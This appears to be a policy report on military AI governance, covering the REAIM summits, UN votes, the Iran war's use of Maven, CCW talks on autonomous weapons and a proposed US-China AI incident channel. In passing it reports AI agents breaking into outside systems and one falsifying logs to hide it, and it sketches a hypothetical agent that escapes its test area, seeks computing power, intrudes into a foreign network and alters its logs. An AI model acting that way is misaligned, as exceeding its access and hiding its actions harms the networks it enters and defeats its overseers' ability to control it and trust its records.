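| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 at the summit | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 40 three weeks later | No | No |

The organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the call. In Seoul, China refused the text mainly because of a line about human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control such decisions. China may have disliked the Seoul wording or preferred to make the concession directly to the United States, where it could get something in return.

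Thirty-five of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit signed the declaration on the last day, 5 February, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The total had reached 40 by 26 February, when RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) appeared. Late signatures are normal for such documents, but 40 is still less than half of the states that attended. The signatories include Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*.

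Delegates told Reuters that some governments did not want to sign joint agreements while relations between the United States and Europe were so uncertain. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said others were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not accept the same ones.

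China's delegation told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control and that the UN should play the main role in setting rules. China does not seem to have officially explained why it did not sign. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article by a Beijing Daily reporter, who thought the principles were too vague and likely to preserve the West's lead in technology. This may be close to the official view, but it is one journalist's explanation.

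The document is fairly mild. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Governments are to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", so each is free to share nothing. An expert commission set up by the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS notes that the document contains none of these.

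At the summit, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, launched voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). These could matter more than another list of principles, because the companies do much of the testing. UNIDIR's director said that REAIM had reached an inflection point. The summit ended without an announcement of a fourth summit.

### Military AI at the General Assembly

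As the summits lost support, their two sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, gained it at the United Nations. In November 2024 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved their resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 states sent views, whereas 73 had done so for a similar report on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) suggests that states have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons.

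A second resolution, whose main practical step was a three-day meeting, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. This time the United States voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China neither opposed it nor abstained. Klare reported that American diplomats said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI.

That meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on little except to keep talking, and Russia opposed any binding measure. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the committee approved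 a third resolution, with 171 votes in favour, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use.

The numbers probably differ because a vote for further discussion commits a government to less than a signature under 20 principles, however mild. The difference doesn't show that governments simply moved from one forum to the other. As RSIS points out, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolutions to bring the summits' ideas to more countries.

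### The Iran war as a test

The United States used AI on a large scale in its war with Iran in 2026. Klare notes that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify some of their targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system, made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

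What went wrong at Minab is still in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Palantir and the officials could both be right. If a database still lists a building as military, software that works as designed will show it to an officer as a possible target, and the officer may or may not check it.

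The pace of the strikes doesn't settle this either, because several people can review targets at the same time. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if each needed ten minutes of review, seven people working at any one time could have handled them all. If each needed an hour, it would have taken about 42, which the US military could easily provide. The answer depends on how many reviewers it actually used, how old their information was and whether they could stop a strike, and the public does not know any of this.

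Several of the declaration's measures bear on the reported causes:

- **Over-reliance on AI:** Under measure G, everyone who used Maven or approved its use should have had training to resist automation bias.
- **Outdated intelligence:** Under measure F, defence staff should be able to audit the data sources behind a system. The wording concerns how engineers develop a system, however, so it may not cover intelligence that officers load into it during a war.
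- **Ignored warnings:** Only the general duty of care in measure E seems to apply, and it is too vague to say who should have listened to whom.

The law of armed conflict is stricter than any of these. It already requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether or not software suggested it. The declaration would have contributed earlier, during training and testing, when good practice might have made a mistake less likely.

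After the strike, the declaration could not have required the Pentagon to publish its findings, let outsiders examine Maven's records or reduce the number of targets per day. Even a supplier may be unable to provide the missing information. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. It is hard for the Pentagon to prove that it followed every measure in the declaration, or for anyone outside to show that it didn't.

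### Are voluntary norms worth having?

Supporters of the declaration have a good argument in its speed. It went from a first draft to 54 endorsements in thirteen months, while diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade without agreeing on a definition. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that armed forces mainly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively. They warn that states are now fielding it under haphazard policies, if any, and with little chance to learn from one another. In 2023 Kahn saw the declaration as a practical path towards binding rules.

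Campaigners for a treaty criticised the declaration harshly from the start. An official of Stop Killer Robots called the February text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The campaign's *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the text's commitments among the weakest any state had proposed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was less critical. The main complaints are that nobody can verify compliance and that the most important rivals did not join.

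These complaints matter more for some measures than for others. A military that tests its targeting system is more likely to hit the right building, even if Russia never tests anything. Most of the ten measures similarly help a country whether or not its rivals adopt them or anyone verifies compliance. A small defence ministry with three people working on AI could also save a lot of time by copying what a larger one has learned. For these measures, the end of the working groups is a loss, and Horowitz and Kahn sensibly suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of the groups' work.

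Brekelmans's dilemma arises when a limit would put a military at a disadvantage, for example by making it take longer over each target. A state will hesitate to accept such a limit if it can't tell whether its enemies have. The declaration avoids this problem by containing almost no such limits. This made it easy to sign, but also meant that it probably changed little that governments did not already want to change.

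A third weakness, which critics discuss less, is that the measures apply to each system separately. The declaration's scope is unusually broad, covering AI in satellites, cyber operations and nuclear command as well as in drones. But a ministry that tests its own software within its defined uses will not find out how that software reacts to an adversary's, or what happens when a hacker feeds it false satellite data and it passes that data to a warning centre.

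Better testing can reduce stability. In the earlier example of the 100 interceptors, country A developed software that found country B's hidden missiles, and the danger came from how well it worked. If A had put the software through legal review, trained its operators, tested it for years and fitted it with an off switch, B would have feared it more.

Measure J of the Declaration concerns "unintended consequences", which Steene and Jenks note can follow from lawful conduct. An unwanted nuclear alert in Moscow would surely qualify. Before approving a system, a ministry's senior officials, who are covered by measure C, could ask how a rival would react if the system worked as planned. They would not need anyone's agreement to do this, but the present text does not commit them to it.

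## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Many of the campaigners who found the Political Declaration too weak want a treaty on one kind of military AI, weapons that choose their own targets. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

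### The Convention and its consensus rule

The Convention dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has separate protocols for mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other kinds of weapon, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Supporters of a treaty want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

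After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can attend. From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to agree on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so governments could work on the content without first deciding whether it would become a treaty.

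The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a result. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of using this rule to stop treaty negotiations. But the rule also helps keep those countries in the talks, since the other parties can't outvote them. Singapore's delegate argued in September 2026 that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and use the most capable systems, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

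### The negotiating text

The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had developed the text through a series of drafts. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The definition does not require AI, so a weapon that follows simple programmed rules can qualify.

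According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained how to read the final definition hours before the group adopted the report. Under that reading, whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. But a system falls outside the definition when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves chosen the specific target or specific group of targets.

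The text takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach. It prohibits systems that nobody could use lawfully and regulates the rest. In the December draft, the prohibition covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or have effects that their users cannot anticipate and limit. Much of this repeats the law of armed conflict, which already applies to every weapon.

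The second tier rests on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December draft listed several ways to provide it:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Users limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, for example by learning during the mission.
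- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.

States were also to review each weapon's legality, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and reduce automation bias.

The September report kept the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but was weaker than the drafts. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The report dropped the drafts' references to ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability. Brazil complained that it no longer recognised the ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate or limit. France's list of missing elements included limits on systems changing their own mission parameters.

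The chair, In den Bosch, had already removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some governments refused the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties they already had.

The December draft includes no outside checks on whether states comply. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and could choose whether to share its practices. Verification would be difficult even if the draft required it, because a software update could remove the need for an operator's approval without changing how a drone looks.

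### Three systems and the definition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an operator tells one to attack any air-defence radar it finds within a certain ten-kilometre square during the next two hours. The definition covers this munition because the software decides which radar to hit. The operator has set the type of target, the place and the time, but under the December draft, setting such parameters does not take a weapon outside the definition.

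If the operator instead picks one radar on a screen and sends the munition to destroy it, the exclusion applies. In a separate United Nations transcript, Norway's delegate gave two other examples of excluded cases: a vehicle with a particular licence plate, and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". In Norway's reading, three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not count as one specific group. The exclusion would also apply to most of the drones in Operation Spider Web, since pilots chose which aircraft to attack.

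The same munition can therefore meet the definition on one mission but not the next. This is hard to reconcile with the chair's statement that capability is what matters. It would be a particular problem for a rule on production or exports, which would have to apply before anyone had chosen a mission.

The definition does not cover a program that recommends targets to an officer. The program identifies targets and may in effect select them, but a person decides whether to attack. The definition sets no minimum amount of time or thought for that decision, although an officer who approves every recommendation within five seconds is arguably hardly intervening. If a military removed the officer and sent the recommendations straight to armed drones, the program and the drones would probably count as one autonomous weapon. South Africa supported saying that the components "operate together" partly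 because this would include functions spread across several systems.

The hardest case is an autonomous satellite that manoeuvres near another. If the satellite carries only cameras, the rules do not cover it, because it has no weapon and steering is not an attack. Turkey also stated for the record that it understands the rules on human control to allow autonomous navigation within limits a person has approved.

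The definition might cover a satellite with a robotic arm that could damage another satellite. The owner could not avoid the definition just by calling it a repair satellite, because the group rejected a test based on purpose. But the owner could argue that the arm is not a weapon, because the definition refers to "one or more weapons" without saying what counts as a weapon.

Even an armed satellite would usually not be covered. Militaries track satellites individually, so an attacker would normally choose a particular one, and the exclusion would then apply. The clearest case for coverage is a guard satellite programmed to disable anything that comes within 50 km. The Convention also applies only in armed conflict, so it would not regulate a threatening approach in peacetime.

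### What governments want

Russia calls the Convention the best forum for the subject but opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general. It told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions".

The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. It asked for several more years of work, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, but not for a treaty.

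China welcomed the report and said it supported developing rules, but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" next step. During the drafting, it objected to wording that might have covered passively activated weapons, which armies have used since the First World War. The objection suggests China wants a fairly narrow definition, though it has kept its position on a treaty vague.

India considers the report a balanced foundation and wants more time for discussion. It warned against stigmatising new technology and against parallel rules in other forums, and pointed out that countries face "different security realities".

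Support for negotiations grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a joint statement in September 2025 in which 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. A group of African states joined the call in March 2026, according to WILPF (2026), and by September 76 states supported it. Seventy of these were parties to the Convention, about 55 percent of all parties, which would be a majority if the parties voted.

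Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty, stricter than the drafts. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

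### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations but failed to get consensus, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The parties instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said they would decide at the end whether it would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

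UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

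The decision is a small step forward because the group must now produce an instrument, whereas before it had to produce only the elements of one. Nakamitsu expects this to require intensive negotiations, although the mandate does not use the word "negotiations". But the group still decides by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a treaty in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

### The General Assembly and other routes

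A few opponents cannot block a resolution at the General Assembly. In 2023 its disarmament committee voted 164 to 5 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. India and Russia voted against and China abstained, according to the United Nations. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its record *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In that resolution, the Assembly urged the Convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

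In October 2026 the committee went further and called for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

The number of votes in favour has hardly changed since 2023, but the Assembly's requests have become more demanding, so support for a treaty has probably grown. The United States has moved towards opposition. It was not among the opponents in 2023, when the Assembly asked only for a report.

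A majority could also try to get around the deadlock. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the Convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, but the delegations would still have to agree on a text. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as the states that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Those states got their treaty in 1997, but China, Russia and the United States never joined. South Africa supports negotiations but warned in September against moving the subject to another forum.

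### The case for a narrow scope

One reason to regulate only autonomous weapons is that diplomats can define them, although doing so took twelve years. Nigeria called the definition "clear, functional, and technologically neutral". The satellite example suggests that this praise is slightly overstated, but the definition works well enough for a loitering munition. Decision support would be much harder to define, because even a spreadsheet that sorts targets by distance helps an officer decide.

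The other reason is that a body of law already exists. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, and negotiators can work out how these duties apply to a weapon that picks its own target. No comparable law sets out how carefully a government must check a warning of nuclear attack. A proposal that also covered nuclear command would probably have lost the support of the nuclear-armed states, none of which voted for the 2025 resolution on nuclear command.

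These are good reasons for this forum, but much of the military AI in the earlier cases falls outside the result. The chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship is not a weapon, and neither is software used to warn a president of incoming missiles. Cyber operations are mostly outside too. In the final week of drafting, several governments wanted to add the words "with lethal force" to the definition. Japan supported the addition because another clause covered systems used without loss of life, but Belgium warned that it could exclude cyber weapons altogether. Even without the added words, a program that only steals data or jams a satellite would be hard to describe as a weapon engaging a target.

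The text also leaves a gap in the case it covers best, the loitering munition that hunts for air-defence radars. The munition might find a radar that also warns of nuclear attack. That radar is still a military target, so the munition could destroy it while complying with every rule in the text. The other side might then think a nuclear strike was about to follow.

One ICRC proposal could direct more autonomous attacks at such targets. It would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC rightly argues that a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military target. But missiles and military radars are also among the things a nuclear-armed state would most fear losing.

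The nuclear risk is not a good reason to reject the proposal, which would protect many civilians. A commander could reduce that risk by using the limits on target type and area to keep munitions away from warning radars and mobile missiles. The December draft included such limits to control a weapon's effects and protect civilians, but it did not require commanders to consider whether a target belonged to a nuclear force.

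## The US-China channel for AI incidents

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover an AI agent that accidentally gets into a foreign military network. An agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites, writing code and logging in to other computers. It isn't a weapon, and the company running it may only have meant to test it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work.

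### From New York to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and discussed official AI talks but did not formalise them, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Officials probably want such a system because, as VOA reports, agents run by AI companies broke into outside computer systems in 2026 and in at least one case falsified logs to hide it.

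Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the US government and China's foreign ministry then each published a list of results. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American list.

| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
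| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Included | Missing |

Trump prefers the term "superintelligence" (SI) because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The change is probably just branding, since the White House uses "SI" for the same technology. But superintelligence literally means AI far more capable than people, which would exclude an agent that guesses a weak password.

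The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

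Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account published by Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention the channel, and the declaration the two presidents issued with Putin that day does not mention AI.

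The next day Bessent also told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first promise would seem to rule out an air-defence battery that fires by itself, while the second might apply only to the start of a campaign. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes either version. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which had an agreed text but concerned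 only nuclear weapons.

United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and that the two countries were preparing for it through their trade talks. Public reports do not make clear whether the meeting went ahead or what it produced. Trump and Xi may meet again in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments have not decided

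Nobody has publicly defined an incident, which is the most basic gap. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The experts VOA interviewed gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include both deliberate attacks that use AI and accidents during research.

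The false intelligence report of spring 2026 shows why the choice matters, because it might not count as an incident under any of these answers. A chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, but no agent broke into anything, nobody was hurt, and the episode was neither a research accident nor an attack.

It is also unclear which government would have to give the warning. Bessent wants either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires the victim of interference to notify the other side, though the victim may know nothing about the source. Requiring the model's home country to give the warning would fill that gap if the company runs the model itself,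 but it would work badly for models that anyone can download, which include many of the leading Chinese ones. If a criminal in a third country runs such a model, its developer may never learn what it did.

Public statements do not identify the staff at either end of the channel. Triolo suggests using technical specialists in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. So far the negotiators have been economic officials, who are not an obvious choice to handle a nuclear scare. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI, whereas several American agencies share responsibility for it, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The two militaries are separately negotiating their memorandum on crisis communication. An AI incident in a military network could therefore fall under both channels,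 and each staff might assume that the other was dealing with it. The American risk reduction centre is already staffed day and night, so it would be a sensible place for the US end.

The governments also haven't explained what should happen after an alert. Some Chinese officials seem to want fairly firm rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a media account linked to Chinese state television, draws on people involved in the negotiations. It calls for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. The last item would make using the channel an obligation. Bessent has spoken only of being able to send a warning.

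### Earlier proposals

Researchers had suggested confidence-building measures for military AI for years. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. When two crewed ships meet, the captains can talk by radio and roughly predict each other's actions. An uncrewed boat follows instructions the other side cannot see, and two of them could react to each other in ways neither navy intended. Rules on how such vehicles behave near others would reduce that risk. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of some areas and sharing standards for testing them.

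Marking might help with software too. A company could give each agent a digital signature that identifies who runs it, so that a victim could quickly find out whom to call. Attackers would omit the signature, but a valid one would make it easier to trace an agent that had strayed by accident.

Ioana Puscas's UNIDIR survey, *AI and International Security* (2023), separates problems in the technology, such as malfunctions, hacking and operators' misplaced trust, from wider dangers such as miscalculation and escalation. The new dialogue's two parts roughly match this division. Exchanging test methods could make malfunctions rarer, and an incident channel might stop people from misreading those that still happen. A 2023 workshop co-organised by OpenAI recommended incident sharing and crisis hotlines. It also recommended joint exercises, which Washington and Beijing do not seem to have planned.

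The proposals closest to the new channel came out in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each wrote a paper for Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 and that helps inform official talks.

Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Each government could adopt this rule by changing its own procedures. Jiang's proposals require more negotiation:

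- red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems
- protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare
- a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the same words for different amounts of autonomy
- a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents

Sisson's rule is easier to adopt than Jiang's but would also be easier to evade. If an American officer approves a list of fifty targets and software chooses when to attack each one, Washington could claim that a human started the attacks. A shared definition might settle whether that was true.

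As Reuters describes the two papers, their proposals would not stop an officer from ordering an AI-enabled attack on a nuclear command network or from spying on one. Acton's suggested norm against all cyber interference with such systems would go further. Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals.

### An intrusion, minute by minute

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Here is a hypothetical one.

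An American company is testing how well an AI agent finds security flaws. A mistake in the settings lets the agent reach the internet, where it looks for extra computing power to finish its task. It gets into the network of a Chinese firm that maintains fibre-optic cables. The agent has no way to detect that some of these cables carry data from early-warning radars to a command centre. It is 3 a.m. in Beijing and late morning in California, where the company's engineers are at work.

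| Minute | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent logs in with a password it found online | Nobody notices for weeks |
| 6 | Chinese security software spots odd commands and disconnects a server; one radar link switches to its backup | Officers think the intruder cut the link |
| 20 | Chinese analysts trace the traffic to a rented server abroad and suspect an American AI agent | They cannot tell who is running it |
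| 35 | The company's monitors notice the agent outside its test area, and an engineer stops it | The agent has altered its logs |
| 60 | The company works out that the agent reached a Chinese network and calls the US government | Lawyers delay the call, or it goes to the wrong agency |
| 90 | Officials confirm that no American agency ordered the intrusion | The few people who know about secret operations will not say |
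| 110 | Washington sends a message | Nobody in Beijing has the authority to act on it |

Even on this optimistic timetable, the message arrives almost two hours after the intrusion began. Reuters cites experts who think leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A missile launched from the United States would land in about half an hour, so the channel could not help Chinese leaders who feared that one was already on its way. Their remaining radars and satellites could help, because a missile attack in progress becomes very unlikely if they have detected nothing after forty minutes.

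But Chinese officers might still believe that the United States was preparing an attack and had begun by testing how to blind them. Within hours, they could disperse mobile missiles or break into American networks in return. The channel could do the most good then, by giving them another explanation before they acted.

At minute six, a Chinese defensive program makes things worse by disconnecting a server, which causes the radar link to switch over. The agent did nothing to the link, but officers who see an intruder and a lost link at almost the same time will naturally assume that one caused the other. Jiang warns of a longer chain, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other side retaliates before it understands what happened.

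Attribution is hard because even if analysts recognise an American model from the way it works, they may not be able to tell whether the US military, a private company, a paying customer or a thief is using it. The cable firm's records would look much the same in each case.

The call from the company to its government is probably the weakest step. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing reporting rules were not written for this. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. China has tighter rules for cyber incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have generally had one hour to report a serious one. So if a Chinese AI agent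 strayed into an American network, Beijing might hear about it sooner than Washington would.

Beijing might then take longer to tell anyone else. Chinese officials tend to wait for their leaders to agree on a response, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks this may take days. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly, but a duty officer would first have to recognise that a cable firm's network was part of nuclear command.

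The governments could save time by sending a short message before they know everything. Jiang envisages one side telling the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Washington could send such a message at minute 60. Beijing could ask a question at minute 20, but asking would reveal that the cable firm mattered.

### Would Beijing believe the message?

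An attacker would also call the intrusion an accident, so a message's value as evidence depends on how much more likely an honest government is to send it than a dishonest one.

Suppose Chinese leaders think an accident and a deliberate operation are equally likely. Washington can stay silent, send a bare denial, or send a denial that lists every machine the agent entered and every password it used. A government running a deliberate operation would be reluctant to send that list because doing so would end its access. The probabilities below are invented.

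| What Beijing receives | How likely after an accident | How likely after a deliberate operation | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| A bare denial | 40% | 55% | 42% |
| A denial with a full list | 50% | 5% | 91% |

The bare denial slightly lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident, because an honest government would often have sent more. The list raises that estimate a lot, although Beijing cannot be sure the list is complete. If a dishonest government would hand over most of its access and hide the rest in 25 percent of cases instead of 5, Beijing would put the chance of an accident at 67 percent after the same message.

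Silence would mean little in the first hour, even though it looks bad in the table, because even an honest government might not have heard from the company yet. With an agreed deadline, Beijing would know how long to wait. But a late message would then look more suspicious, so it would be better to have no deadline than one that companies cannot meet.

If both governments had promised to follow Sisson's rule that only humans may start such attacks, an American message saying that no human had ordered this one would reassure Beijing about American intentions. It would also be an admission that an American company had lost control of its agent, which officials might be slow to put in writing.

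The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would not have applied. The agent belonged to a company and made no military decision, and disconnecting a server is not a major military operation.

### The case against the channel

A government could attack on purpose and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent, but it could also make that claim through its embassy. The excuse is plausible with or without a channel because agents do stray. A channel would at least let the victim ask for specific facts and compare them with its own records. The two governments could also agree that the country an agent came from must stop it and help repair the damage whatever the cause, so that a government couldn't escape these duties by claiming an accident.

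Secrecy is a more serious problem. A useful report might reveal what a model can do, how it got into a network and which networks are weak. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Washington has formally accused Chinese companies of copying American models, so it will not want to send China technical details. China would have as much to lose. Chinese analysts searching for the agent might also find a real American spying tool in the same network, which would make a truthful American message about the agent look like a lie.

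The governments could limit these leaks by agreeing in advance on a short form that gives the time, the affected addresses, whether the agent has stopped and whom to call. None of this would reveal how the model works. The fuller list that made the denial credible would reveal more, so a government would have to decide during the crisis how much secrecy to give up to be believed.

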